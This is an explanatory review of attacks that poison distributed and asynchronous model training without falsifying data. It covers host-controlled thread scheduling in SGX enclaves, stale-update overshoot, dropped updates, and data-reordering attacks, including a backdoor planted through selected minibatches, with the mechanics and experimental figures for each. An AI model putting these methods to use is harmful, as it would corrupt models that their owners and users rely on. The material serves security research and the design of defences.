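# Defences against poisoning of distributed and asynchronous training, and whether they cover manipulated scheduling

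## What is asynchronous training, and where can an attacker interfere?

Asynchronous training trains one machine-learning model on many processors or computers at once. Each machine works at its own pace, and its results update the shared model as soon as they arrive, without waiting for slower machines. This saves time but makes the finished model depend on the order in which results arrive. An attacker can therefore corrupt the model not only by falsifying data or computations, but also by controlling when honest computations run and take effect. Most published defences target false contributions, and it is less clear how far they also cover manipulated timing.

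### Stochastic gradient descent

Training of this kind nearly always uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and a loss function measures how far the model's outputs lie from the right answers. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. A gradient over the whole training set would cost too much at every step. SGD estimates it from a small random sample, the minibatch, and a number called the learning rate scales the step. Write w(t) for the model after t updates, g for the gradient on a minibatch and η for the learning rate. One step is then

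w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t)).

*Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber et al., 2020) gives a typical version of the procedure. The program shuffles the training set, cuts it into minibatches and takes one step per minibatch. A full pass through the data is an epoch. The learning rate starts at 0.1, and the program divides it by ten each time a set number of epochs has passed. This learning-rate decay allows long steps early on and shorter ones later for fine-tuning. The procedure is deterministic on a single processor with a fixed random seed, so the same data and settings always produce the same model, but it loses this property when training is asynchronous.

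### Three ways to divide the work

Workers are the machines, processes or threads that compute gradients, and the server is the machine that holds the shared model. A worker sends the server an update, usually its gradient multiplied by the learning rate, and the server applies it. In federated learning, where the training data stay on phones or with other private owners, the workers are called clients. On a single computer, threads can act as workers and write directly to a shared copy of the model in memory, without a server.

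Synchronous training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current model to the workers, waits for all or most of them to answer, averages their gradients and updates the model. Slow workers, called stragglers, can therefore delay training. Maranjyan (2026), in *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data*, points out that some workers fall behind even in a cluster of identical machines, because of overheating, hardware faults or network trouble. According to *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025), stragglers on identical graphics processors (GPUs) delayed training by 32% and wasted 24% of GPU resources.

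In asynchronous training, the server applies each update as soon as it arrives, without waiting for the other workers. It then sends the new model back to that worker alone, and the worker starts again. Buffered (or semi-asynchronous) training is a middle ground in which the server collects updates until it has a set number or a fixed time has passed, then applies them together.

A small invented example shows the difference. Workers A and B each take one second to compute a gradient, worker C takes ten, and messages take no time. The table covers the first ten seconds and assumes that C's gradient arrives just after the last ones from A and B.

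| | Synchronous | Buffered, three updates per batch | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients used | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Changes to the model | 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Idle time of A and of B | 9 seconds each | none | none |
| Changes to the model while C computes | 0 | 6 | 20 |

Some gradients come from old versions of the model, so seven times as many gradients do not give seven times as much progress. In *PoiSAFL*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe fully asynchronous federated learning as slow to converge for this reason, and buffered training as the compromise. *Ringleader ASGD* (2025) recounts that, for a long time, the known asynchronous methods had worse guaranteed running times than the best synchronous method, even if communication took no time and every worker had the same data. Methods in Maranjyan's dissertation are the first to match the synchronous method's guarantee.

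Faster workers also have more influence on the model in asynchronous training. C supplies a third of the gradients in the synchronous column but only one in twenty-one in the asynchronous column. If only C holds some kind of data, the asynchronous model will learn little from that data.

According to Maranjyan, synchronous training remains the dominant approach for large models. But for reinforcement learning of language models at scale, Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of sixteen open-source libraries, calls asynchronous training the dominant paradigm. This is because a model can take hours to generate one batch of the answers it will learn from, and in a synchronous set-up the training GPUs sit idle during that time. In asynchronous systems, the answers go stale because an older version of the model generated them.

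### Staleness, and how honest workers can overshoot

The staleness, or delay, of an update is the number of updates that the server has applied between the worker's reading of the model and the application of that worker's own update. The usual symbol is τ (tau). In the notation of Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, slightly simplified, the asynchronous step is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t−τ)).

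A worker computes a gradient on one version of the model, and the server subtracts it from the current version, which is τ updates newer. In synchronous training, τ is always 0. Some papers count this delay from 1 instead of 0. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fresh gradient a delay of 1. Pang and colleagues count the same way, so if a worker trained on w(0) and its work goes into w(3), they give it a staleness of 3, where the definition above gives 2.

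The effect of staleness is easiest to see with a single parameter x and the loss x²/2, whose gradient is x and whose minimum is at x = 0. If training starts at x = 8 with a learning rate of 0.5, one worker taking three steps in sequence moves x from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1, and the loss falls from 32 to 0.5.

If three workers read the model at the same moment, each finds x = 8, correctly computes the gradient 8 and proposes a step of −4. The server applies the three steps as they arrive, with staleness 0, 1 and 2, and the model moves to 4, then 0, then −4, where the loss is 8. Every step pointed towards the optimum when its worker computed it, but the third moved the model past it. A fourth such gradient would take the model to −8, where the loss is 32 again, and a fifth to −12, where the loss is higher than at the start. A synchronous server would have averaged the three identical gradients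 and taken one step, to 4.

The damage depends on the learning rate η as well as the delay. In this example, k gradients from the same point multiply x by (1 − kη), so the model overshoots the optimum when kη exceeds 1 and ends farther from it than it started when kη exceeds 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, three stale gradients bring x to 5.6 and three sequential steps bring it to about 5.8, so staleness helps slightly in that case.

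Ordinary asynchronous training mostly stays within that harmless region. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attribute its convergence to threads running at similar rates on average, so that most updates are computed from a recent state of the model. Maranjyan's proofs allow computation times to vary with the hardware and the environment, but explicitly assume that this variation is non-adversarial and does not depend on the optimisation algorithm. An attacker who delays particular workers because of what they are computing breaks this assumption, so the proofs no longer apply.

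### Data, content and timing

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model through its training. Gao and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which make the model worse in general, from targeted ones, which make it fail in a way the attacker chooses, such as only on inputs with a hidden trigger. Both kinds usually work through false content. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, for instance by swapping their labels, so that even a correctly computed gradient is harmful. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update before it reaches the server.

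Research on defences usually treats the source of interference as a Byzantine worker, which may send anything, whether through fault or malice. Otsuka and colleagues write δ for the fraction of the n workers that are Byzantine, and assume that the rest follow the protocol. A defence typically guarantees a bounded error as long as δ stays below some limit, often one half.

An attacker can target the timing and order of updates separately from their content. An update depends on the examples in the minibatch, the gradient the worker computes from them, and when the server applies it. Data poisoning falsifies the examples, and model poisoning falsifies the gradient. Scheduling-level manipulation leaves both genuine but changes how old the gradient is when the server applies it, which updates come before it, how often a given worker gets a turn, and whether the update arrives at all. In the overshoot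 example, δ was zero. If an attacker had arranged that sequence on purpose, the model would still have ended at −4, even though the attack met the assumption of defences that rely on the share of false workers being small.

### Who can affect timing or order

**A worker that chooses when and how often it reports** sees its own data and every model the server sends it. To be safe, security analyses tend to assume it sees more. Otsuka and colleagues let Byzantine workers see all the honest workers' computations, and Gao and colleagues test their defence against an attacker who has every worker's updates and knows which defence is running. But the worker controls only its own timing. It can hold an update back until it is stale or flood the server with updates.

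By flooding, a single worker can supply nearly all the updates and make honest gradients much staler. Suppose worker A in the table skips the computation and returns an arbitrary vector a hundred times a second. In ten seconds it supplies 1,000 of the 1,011 updates. Although A cannot stop C, the staleness of C's honest gradient rises from 20 to 1,010. In buffered training, moderate changes of pace can also help an attacker. Pang and colleagues have their malicious workers adjust how often they take part, as well as send false updates. The researchers note that, for the same number of changes to the model, a slow worker has more influence under buffering than under full asynchrony.

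**A party on the network.** *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sits between the clients and the server, for example by jamming a wireless link, compromising a router or diverting internet routes. If the traffic is encrypted, the attacker can tell which clients take part in a round but cannot read their updates. In an open system, the attacker can also enrol as a client and receive the global model each round. A weaker version of the attacker sees only a fixed subset of the clients. The attack in the paper drops the traffic of chosen clients. The paper considers synchronous rounds, where a dropped update is simply missing. In asynchronous training, an attacker in the same position should also be able to delay a message, which would increase its staleness without altering its contents.

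**Whoever feeds the data.** This may be a storage service, a data-loading program or the source of the random numbers that shuffle the training set. The feeder sees the examples and decides which of them share a minibatch and which come early or late, so it can interfere without adding or altering any. This can happen without asynchrony, because SGD is sensitive to order even on one processor. For example, a model with a single parameter x might train on two examples, one with the loss x²/2, which pulls x towards 0, and one with the loss (x−8)²/2, which pulls it towards 8. If x starts at 4 and the learning rate is 0.5, training on the first example and then the second moves x to 2 and then to 5. The opposite order moves it to 6 and then to 3, because the later example has the stronger pull. Random shuffling normally evens this out over many steps, but a feeder who controls the shuffle can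 prevent that.

The host is whoever runs the operating system, virtual-machine software or cluster scheduler beneath the workers. On an unprotected machine, it can read and rewrite everything, so it hardly needs to manipulate timing. Timing matters once the customer uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that shields a program's memory and code from the operating system. The customer can also use attestation, a statement signed by the hardware, to check that the right code has started on the right data. The host then cannot alter the model, the gradients or the examples. But it still decides when each thread runs, and it can pause a thread after it has computed its gradient and before it has written the result. Pausing three threads at that point and releasing them one after another would reproduce the sequence 4, 0, −4.

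The host can also see some of what a shielded program does. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues studied Intel's SGX, a TEE, and list system calls and memory access patterns among the things that remain visible. The operating system can track which 4-kilobyte pages of memory an SGX program uses. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the host can tell roughly which images a thread has just picked for its minibatch.

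Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov had already analysed an idealised host of this sort in *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (2018). They assumed an adversarial scheduler that knows the threads' random choices and sets the order of every step the threads take in shared memory, and they studied how much it could slow convergence. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues instead paused and resumed threads to damage the finished model.

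## Can thread scheduling alone corrupt a model?

An attacker can corrupt a model just by controlling when honest training threads run. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this an asynchronous poisoning attack. In their tests on a small image classifier, a few badly timed updates reduced accuracy from above 90% to the level of an untrained network. Other updates made the model assign more than a third of all images to one class. However, they never ran the complete attack on a model training inside protected hardware, and nobody else appears to have done so.

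### Why an enclave does not control its own threads

A customer outsources training by giving an untrained model and a training set to a cloud provider. The customer does not trust the provider's software, so it asks for the training to run inside an enclave, a region of memory that Intel's SGX shields. Chiron, a research system from 2018, had already combined enclaves with asynchronous training. The training program is public, but the finished parameters and at least part of the training set are secret. The attacker is the host, which aims to damage or bias the customer's model.

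*Controlled Data Races in Enclaves* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2023) traces the host's control over threads to the design of SGX. An enclave cannot create threads, so untrusted code creates each one outside and then binds it to a slot inside. SGX leaves thread management out of the trusted part of a program to keep that part as small as possible. It also does not guarantee the order of calls into the enclave. The operating system can interrupt an enclave thread at will, using a timer or a page fault, which happens when a program touches a page of memory that the operating system has marked as absent. According to the paper, this control is fine enough to advance a thread one instruction at a time.

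In most programs, pausing a thread delays the result but doesn't change it. In asynchronous SGD, other threads keep changing the model during the pause, so the same computation can have a different effect when the thread resumes. Attestation cannot detect this because it checks the code and data at the start, and both are genuine.

### An old learning rate

The simplest version, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the indiscriminate attack, exploits learning-rate decay. They took an example program for asynchronous training from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and added decay with PyTorch's standard tools because the program had none. Each thread in the modified program keeps and lowers its own learning rate.

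The host pauses one thread early in training, when its learning rate is 0.1, and lets the others train until theirs has fallen to 0.001. When the paused thread resumes, it still multiplies its gradients by 0.1, so its steps are 100 times too large. The host does not need to know anything about the data, because it can pause a thread at the start of training and wait, provided the program lets the other threads continue without it.

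A one-parameter example shows why a learning rate that worked well early in training can do harm later. The loss 25x², whose gradient is 50x, represents a narrow valley with its minimum at x = 0. With a learning rate of 0.001, each step multiplies x by 0.95, so the model settles slowly towards the minimum. With a rate of 0.1, each step multiplies x by −4. A model at x = 0.01 then moves to −0.04, 0.16 and −0.64, and its loss rises from 0.0025 to about 10. The steps grow because each one leaves the model further from the minimum, where the slope is steeper. The small rate therefore lets a model settle in valleys that are too narrow for the large one.

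The main experiments used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 validation images in ten equally common classes. The learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 150 and to 0.001 at epoch 250, and the attack came at epoch 350. One update with the old rate usually did not destroy the model. Each additional update lowered accuracy further, and in most cases several were needed to reduce it to chance. LeNet-5, a smaller and older network, needed fewer. In the notes to an earlier release of their code, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues put the loss of accuracy from a single malicious update between 6% and 60%, so an attacker who can apply only one has little control over the result.

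### A minibatch that favours one class

The "focused" attack also relies on an old learning rate, but the host chooses which minibatch the oversized update comes from. Minibatches are random samples, so some contain too many images of one class by chance. The host watches a thread until the thread picks such a minibatch for the class the host wants to promote, then pauses the thread before it reads the model. When the thread resumes near the end of training, it reads the current parameters and computes a correct gradient from them. Only the learning rate is old, so the update's staleness can be zero by the usual definition.

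To see why an uneven minibatch biases the model, suppose that a nearly finished model gives the right class a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the other nine classes. The last layer of the network adds a constant to each class's score. With the usual loss function for classification, an image of the target class contributes a gradient of −ε to the target's constant, and an image of any other class contributes ε/9. If the target class makes up a share q of the minibatch, the average is

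−εq + (1 − q) · ε/9 = ε(1 − 10q)/9.

At q = 0.1, the pushes cancel exactly. At q = 0.3, the average is −2ε/9. SGD subtracts the gradient, so this raises the constant and the target class's score on every image. In ordinary training, the effect is tiny and later minibatches counter it, but a learning rate 100 times too large gives one minibatch the weight of a hundred.

The host must recognise a suitable minibatch. This is easy in the PyTorch example because the program shuffles with a fixed, public random seed, so anyone can work out every minibatch before training begins. If the seed is secret, the host can follow the thread's memory accesses instead. The program shuffles a list of index numbers, not the images themselves, so each image keeps the same address throughout training. The host must also know which class of image each address holds. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that labels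 are often less secret than images, and that customers may add a large public collection such as ImageNet to their own data. A host that can tell only which images share a label, and not what the label means, can still bias the model towards some class.

### How often chance supplies the right minibatch

The host has to wait for an uneven minibatch, because it cannot compose one. With 64 images per minibatch and ten equally common classes, the number X of images from a chosen class follows a binomial distribution with an average of 6.4. The chance of at least 19 is

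P(X ≥ 19) = Σ C(64, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(64−k), summed over k from 19 to 64, ≈ 0.0000101.

One epoch of CIFAR-10 has 50,000/64 = 781.25 minibatches, so 200 epochs have 156,250. Multiplying this by the probability that a minibatch reaches the threshold of 19 images gives about 1.6, which agrees with the paper's estimate of one or two minibatches with a 30% share. The estimate depends on rounding, because 19 images are 29.7% of 64. With a threshold of 20 images, the expected number falls to 0.4. With a threshold of 18, it rises to 6, the paper's figure for a 28% share.

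The calculation assumes that the learning rate first drops after 200 epochs, but in the experiments it dropped after 150. In 150 epochs there are 117,188 minibatches, of which an expected 1.2 are suitable for a given class, and the chance that none are is about 31%. If each worker makes its own full pass through the data in every epoch, the host has more minibatches to choose from.

The table below lists the configurations that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues considered practical. The prediction rate is the share of validation images the model assigns to the target class, which should be about 10%. The researchers tried each of three classes as the target and averaged ten runs. The expected numbers come from the binomial formula, for one pass through the data per epoch.

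| Images per minibatch | Share of the target class | Expected number in 200 epochs | Attack threads | Prediction rate, three target classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 20% (26 images) | 28 | 4 | 11.1%, 16.7%, 17.3% |
| 64 | 30% (19 images) | 1.6 | 2 | 32.9%, 26.4%, 36.6% |
| 32 | 40% (13 images) | 1.7 | 1 | 23.1%, 37.3%, 36.4% |

Each attack thread needs a suitable minibatch of its own, because the next one it draws will probably not favour the same class. The host therefore pauses several threads, each on its own suitable minibatch, and releases them one after another at the end. If minibatches hold 64 images and all workers together make one pass over the data per epoch, a run of 200 epochs has only about a 47% chance of containing enough suitable minibatches for two threads to target a given class. An attacker who accepts any of the ten classes will almost always find two minibatches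 that favour the same one.

The effect was weak with 128 images per minibatch. For one of the three classes, four attack threads raised the prediction rate only to 11.1%. Class shares also vary less in larger minibatches. Their standard deviation is 3.75 percentage points with 64 images but 0.9 points with 1,024, so a 30% share would practically never occur with 1,024. With 32 images the results were noisier, and additional attack threads tended to wreck the model. Raising the target class's share of the minibatch to about 50% increased the model's bias towards that class, but beyond that the results became unpredictable. The researchers suspect that the model cannot handle minibatches that never occur in normal training.

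Estimates of the bias also changed between versions of the work. Sanchez Vicarte's master's thesis of December 2019 gives a maximum of about twice the normal prediction rate. The earlier code release gives the same figure for ResNet-18 and 3.5 times the normal rate for a LeNet-style network. The published paper reports nearly four times for ResNet-18. All ten runs behind each average started from the same trained model, so they do not show how much the effect varies between trained models.

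A customer who tests the finished model would notice the stronger versions of this attack. At a prediction rate of 37.3%, the model assigns 3,730 of the 10,000 validation images to a class that has only 1,000 members. At least 2,730 of these predictions are wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 72.7%, compared with more than 90% before the attack. The weaker results with 128 images would be harder to spot. The customer would not learn from the test why the model is bad, and retraining it on the same host would expose it to the same attack. None of the experiments planted a hidden trigger that would leave accuracy on ordinary images intact.

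### Many small updates from one state

Both attacks described so far need a thread that holds an outdated learning rate. The stale-parameter attack works without one, after the last decay, when every thread takes equally small steps. The host makes many threads read the same state of the model, lets each compute its gradient, and then has them apply their updates one after another. The combined updates overshoot, as they did from 8 to −4 in the earlier one-parameter example, but on a larger scale.

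The attack does not work with ordinary minibatches. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that even large numbers of stale updates made no noticeable difference to the accuracy of a converged model. They attribute this to the model already being at a minimum of the loss, where the gradients point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. The host therefore again selects minibatches that favour one class, so that the gradients point in similar directions.

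A simple calculation shows how much agreement matters. Suppose that each of N gradients is the sum of a shared part b and an independent random part with mean zero and average squared length s². If the threads apply all N with learning rate η, the average squared distance that the model moves is

η² · (N²|b|² + N·s²).

The shared part moves the model in proportion to N and the random part in proportion to √N, so with 400 threads the shared part grows 400-fold and the random part only 20-fold. On a converged model, b is close to zero for ordinary minibatches and grows as the minibatches become more uneven. With a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred fully aligned updates would move the model as far as one update at 0.1.

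The experiments are consistent with this. Using minibatches of 32 images, the researchers tried 100 to 1,000 threads when the target class made up 20% or 30% of each minibatch, 25 to 600 threads at 40%, and 20 to 50 threads at 100%. With more uneven minibatches, fewer threads were enough to lower accuracy from its original 93%. The model also became biased towards the target class, generally more so with more threads, although minibatches made up entirely of that class were again an exception.

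In this case, about 0.33% of minibatches are suitable, with nine or more of their 32 images from a given class. That is roughly 1,000 minibatches in 200 epochs, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect. But the host can start collecting them only after the last decay, which in the experimental schedule leaves epochs 250 to 350 and about 500 suitable minibatches.

The number of threads is the harder requirement to meet, because each thread holds only one update while it waits. A job with eight workers is far below the tested range. Google's Downpour and Microsoft's Project Adam trained networks asynchronously on tens to thousands of processors, so jobs with hundreds of workers did exist. An enclave's configuration also caps the number of threads, so a customer who sets a low cap should be able to limit the attack on any single machine.

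Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker might not need uneven minibatches. If the model has not yet converged, for example while it adjusts to the new learning rate just after the final decay, gradients from a single state should all point roughly downhill and so reinforce one another. The host would then not have to watch the data.

### The untested parts of the attack

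No complete framework for asynchronous training in SGX was publicly available, so the researchers split their demonstration between two programs. One, written in C, ran in an enclave on an ordinary Intel desktop processor. Its threads drew minibatches from CIFAR-10 and wrote to shared memory as training threads would, but did not compute gradients. A modified operating system halted all the threads except one. It made each access to an image of the target class cause a page fault, and counted the faults until a minibatch contained enough such images. It then held that thread back until the others had finished, released it, and shut it down after its update. This confirmed that a host can observe and pause enclave threads as precisely as the focused attack requires, but the program did not train a model, so it could not show whether the attack damages one.

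The PyTorch program did train ResNet-18, but outside an enclave. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues trained the network until it converged and saved its state. Attack threads then applied the malicious updates directly to the saved model, and in the focused attack they waited for a minibatch with the required share. The researchers consider this functionally equivalent to an attack through scheduling. That is plausible for the indiscriminate and focused attacks, which need only a few updates to arrive at the right time. The researchers also released code that can carry out both attacks in full, with the operating system pausing PyTorch processes during training.

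The released code only simulates the stale-parameter attack. The researchers argue that their enclave test also validates this attack, because both use the same techniques. But that test held back only one attack thread, so it did not show that a host can catch hundreds of threads on suitable minibatches, make them all read the same state of the model, and release them in turn.

In all three attacks, the host must act near the end of training. A malicious update raises the loss, but the honest threads' later updates lower it again unless the model has diverged permanently. The host therefore waits until the other threads have finished or nearly finished. It must also stop the attack thread immediately after its last malicious update, and the program must still output the model normally. The PyTorch program does so with only a warning, which the host can suppress. The enclave program needs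 a routine that lets a terminated thread exit cleanly. A program that withheld the model whenever a worker disappeared should block this way of finishing the attack, but fault-tolerant systems are designed to continue after losing a worker.

Whether the indiscriminate and focused attacks work also depends on where the training system keeps the learning rate. Many systems keep it on the central server, which applies it to whatever gradients arrive. Both attacks then fail, because a paused worker has no old rate to bring back and pausing the server would stop all training. Chiron keeps the rate on the workers to reduce the server's load, which leaves it open to both attacks. Systems with several servers may also be exposed if each stores its own rate, because the host could pause one and let the rest continue, but the researchers did not try this. The stale-parameter attack remains possible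 in all these designs. Making threads wait for each other at the end of each epoch would stop the other two attacks but not this one, because it needs no long pause.

### Later work

As of October 2026, the evidence that scheduling alone can corrupt a model appears to come from one research group, one main network and one small set of images. No other group appears to have published a replication, and nobody appears to have tested a defence against the attack. The attack also appears not to have been demonstrated on a model larger than ResNet-18, on a language model, or on training inside a protected GPU. The original attack applied only to processors with SGX, and the released PyTorch code can use a GPU only to speed up experiments outside an enclave.

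Two papers on enclaves, *SmashEx* (2021) and *SIGY* (2024), cite the work, but they concern ways of breaking into SGX enclaves through exceptions and signals. *SmashEx* describes the attack as exploiting "faulty thread synchronization logic". Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues had already rejected that reading. Earlier attacks used thread scheduling to exploit programming errors, whereas asynchronous SGD omits synchronisation on purpose, to save time, and even a correct implementation is vulnerable.

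The difference affects which repairs would work. Chen and colleagues built a tool that searches enclave programs for data races, which occur when two threads can access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. In four software kits for SGX and eight open-source projects, the tool reported 1,780 possible races involving 476 shared variables. The usual repair is a lock, which lets only one thread use the data at a time. But a lock around only the write to the model would not stop an asynchronous poisoning attack. A thread could still compute its gradient, be paused, then take the lock and apply the outdated update. A lock around the whole step, from reading the model to writing the result, would prevent this, but the threads would then train one after another and lose the benefit of running in parallel.

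Recent work on securing asynchronous training often starts from a threat other than manipulated scheduling. For example, Otsuka and colleagues designed their 2026 method, Throttle, to reduce the weight of updates from fast clients that dominate training. In an asynchronous poisoning attack, the host does its damage through threads that it has slowed down.

An attacker outside the host may still be able to observe the timing of training. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) recorded the unencrypted messages that a 5G base station uses to assign radio capacity to each device. From these messages, they could follow three federated-learning clients as each received the model, went quiet to compute and uploaded its update. They could also infer which family of neural network a client was training, with an F1 score of 0.930, where 1 is perfect. Their receiver only listened and the training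 ran in synchronous rounds, so the study does not replicate the poisoning attack.

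## What can an attacker achieve by reordering data or dropping updates?

An attacker who supplies the training data or carries the updates can damage a model without pausing any threads. In experiments on small models, rearranging genuine examples reduced image classifiers to chance accuracy, and blocking the updates of five clients left a model almost unable to recognise one class of text. Most of the damage from rearrangement came from minibatches that were no longer random samples, and changing only the order of ordinary minibatches did far less.

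### Why order changes the result

In the earlier example with two training examples, x ended at 5 or at 3 depending on which example came first. Each step moves the model, so the next gradient comes from a different place. Suppose that two minibatches A and B have gradients g_A and g_B at the starting point w. Write H_A and H_B for their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the model moves. Training on A and then on B gives approximately

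w − η(g_A + g_B) + η² · H_B g_A.

The opposite order has η² · H_A g_B as its last term. In the example, x starts at 4, the gradients are 4 and −4, both second derivatives are 1 and η is 0.5. The last term is +1 or −1 depending on the order, so x ends at 5 or 3.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, apply the same expansion to a whole epoch. The sum of the gradients at the starting point is the same in any order, but the correction depends on order because, for every pair of minibatches, it contains the later one's Hessian multiplied by the earlier one's gradient. Over a long run, random shuffling evens out the order-dependent part, but an attacker can choose orders that make it add up. The correction grows with the square of the learning rate, so order matters most when the steps are large.

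### Rearranging genuine examples

Shumailov and colleagues study an attacker that feeds the data to the model. In the black-box version, the attacker sees the data but not the model, and knows nothing about the data beforehand. During the first epoch it passes the data on unchanged and uses them to train a small model of its own, the surrogate. From then on it orders examples by the surrogate's loss, for instance from easy to hard. The loss substitutes for the size of the gradient, which takes more computation, since badly misjudged examples tend to have large gradients.

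The attacker can use this ranking in three ways. "Reordering" changes only the order of the minibatches. "Reshuffling" regroups the examples into new minibatches but still uses each example once. "Replacing" repeats some examples and leaves others out.

The table shows test accuracy for minibatches of 32, with ranges covering four ways of arranging the ranked data. CIFAR-100 contains small pictures in 100 classes, and AG News contains news articles classified by topic. In two columns, the attacker kept rearranging the data it had collected in the first epoch.

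| Data and model | No attack | Reordering, first-epoch data | Reordering, fresh data each epoch | Reshuffling, first-epoch data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 89.4–90.3% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 72.4–74.9% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News, small text classifier | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 90.1–91.0% | 56.5–89.2% |

Reordering intact minibatches lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points when the data were fresh in each epoch, whatever the minibatch size. The much larger drops with first-epoch data occurred in image models that had fitted their training data almost perfectly, with a training accuracy above 99%. This suggests that much of the harm came from repeating the same minibatches rather than from their order.

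Reshuffling was far more destructive. The figures in the table are for the best model of each run, and on CIFAR-10 that model comes from the first epoch, before the attack began. Afterwards, accuracy stayed close to guessing. Even with fresh data, one of the arrangements held CIFAR-10 accuracy to 35%. Regrouping examples also leaves the sum of the gradients at the starting point unchanged, but a minibatch of only hard or only similar examples has a larger gradient than a mixed one, so the corrections grow.

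Some of the settings probably favoured the attacker. The CIFAR-10 models were trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD, at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times Adam's usual default. Shumailov and colleagues found that the attacks need a high enough learning rate.

The attacker only has to interfere briefly. In another experiment, the researchers attacked only the tenth epoch and shuffled the data normally in the others. Reordering minibatches from easy to hard in that one epoch left accuracy 3% lower at epoch 100. Minibatches that each held a single class set training back for more than 90 epochs. The thread-scheduling attacks had to come near the end of training, but an attacker who controls the data order can apparently do lasting harm early on.

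Replacing examples can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input carries a trigger. The attacker computes the gradient of a minibatch of images that carry the trigger and are labelled with that answer. It then draws 300 random minibatches of genuine images and feeds the model the one whose gradient is closest to it. The model never trains on an image with the trigger, but its parameters change roughly as if it had.

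Shumailov and colleagues tried this on VGG16, another image network, with CIFAR-10 and triggers that cover 30% of the picture. With a flag-like pattern and access to the model, the attacker made 91% of triggered images fall into the target class, give or take 13 points between classes. Without access to the model, the figure was between 49% and 68%, depending on the minibatch size. A pattern of nine white lines was much less effective, at 34% with access and 18% without. Chance is about 10%. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so a customer who tested only those would not notice the attack. However, counting how often each example was used should expose it, because the attack repeats some examples and omits others.

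### How far the evidence reaches

A later experiment found a much smaller effect, but it also let the attacker rearrange much less data. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) targets the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common network component that outputs zero and passes back no gradient when its input is negative. A unit whose input is negative for every example therefore stops learning. The attacker has full access to the model and picks a short run of examples to place before the rest. At each position, it tries unused examples from a pool of 5,000 and keeps the one that leaves the smallest sum of weights in a chosen layer.

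On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training, placing 100 chosen examples first lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%, or 89 more errors on 10,000 test images. Part of this loss may be chance, because Li and colleagues ran each condition only once and the loss did not grow steadily with the number of chosen examples. Placing 20 first lowered accuracy by 0.54 points, while placing 50 first lowered it by 0.26. Adding 200 synthetic images to the training set did far more harm, in most cases lowering accuracy to between 86% and 88%, even though the program shuffled the data.

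*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that order accounts for 83% to 89% of the norm of the gradient accumulated over an epoch. To measure this, LeDoux restored the model to its state at the start of an epoch and ran three more epochs from there, each with a new shuffle. LeDoux attributes the part of the original gradient that lies along the average of the three new gradients to content, and the remainder to ordering.

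This percentage does not measure what an attacker could achieve, because the share was 87% under ordinary shuffling too, where the effects of the order mostly cancelled over time. The calculation also needs checking. LeDoux defines the two parts as perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between them should be zero, but the preprint reports values of about 0.4.

The trained models are better evidence that order can matter. LeDoux trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers modulo 9,973 from 0.3% of all possible pairs. The model reached 0.30% test accuracy after 5,000 epochs when the examples were reshuffled every epoch, but 99.5% within 659 epochs when they stayed in one random order. It never rose above chance when the examples were sorted by answer, so that each minibatch covered only eight or nine neighbouring answers, much like the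 single-class minibatches that Shumailov and colleagues used.

But this task is unusual. LeDoux explains that almost any fixed order contains periodic patterns that happen to be useful for modular arithmetic. In a smaller version of the task with 26.5% of the pairs, the model also succeeded with new shuffles, and a fixed order saved only 9% to 32% of the epochs.

The expansion applies to any model that learns by gradient steps, so order should have some effect at every scale. These experiments used small networks and many passes over the data, so it is still unknown how large an effect an attacker could cause in a large model. Large language models often see most of their data only once, so an attacker who needs the first epoch to collect examples would instead have to hold back and rearrange a large stretch of the stream. None of the three papers tests asynchronous training, and LeDoux says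 that distributed training where each worker shuffles separately is unexplored. A feeder that serves only one worker would have less control in that setting, because the other workers' updates would come between the ones it influences.

### The random number generator

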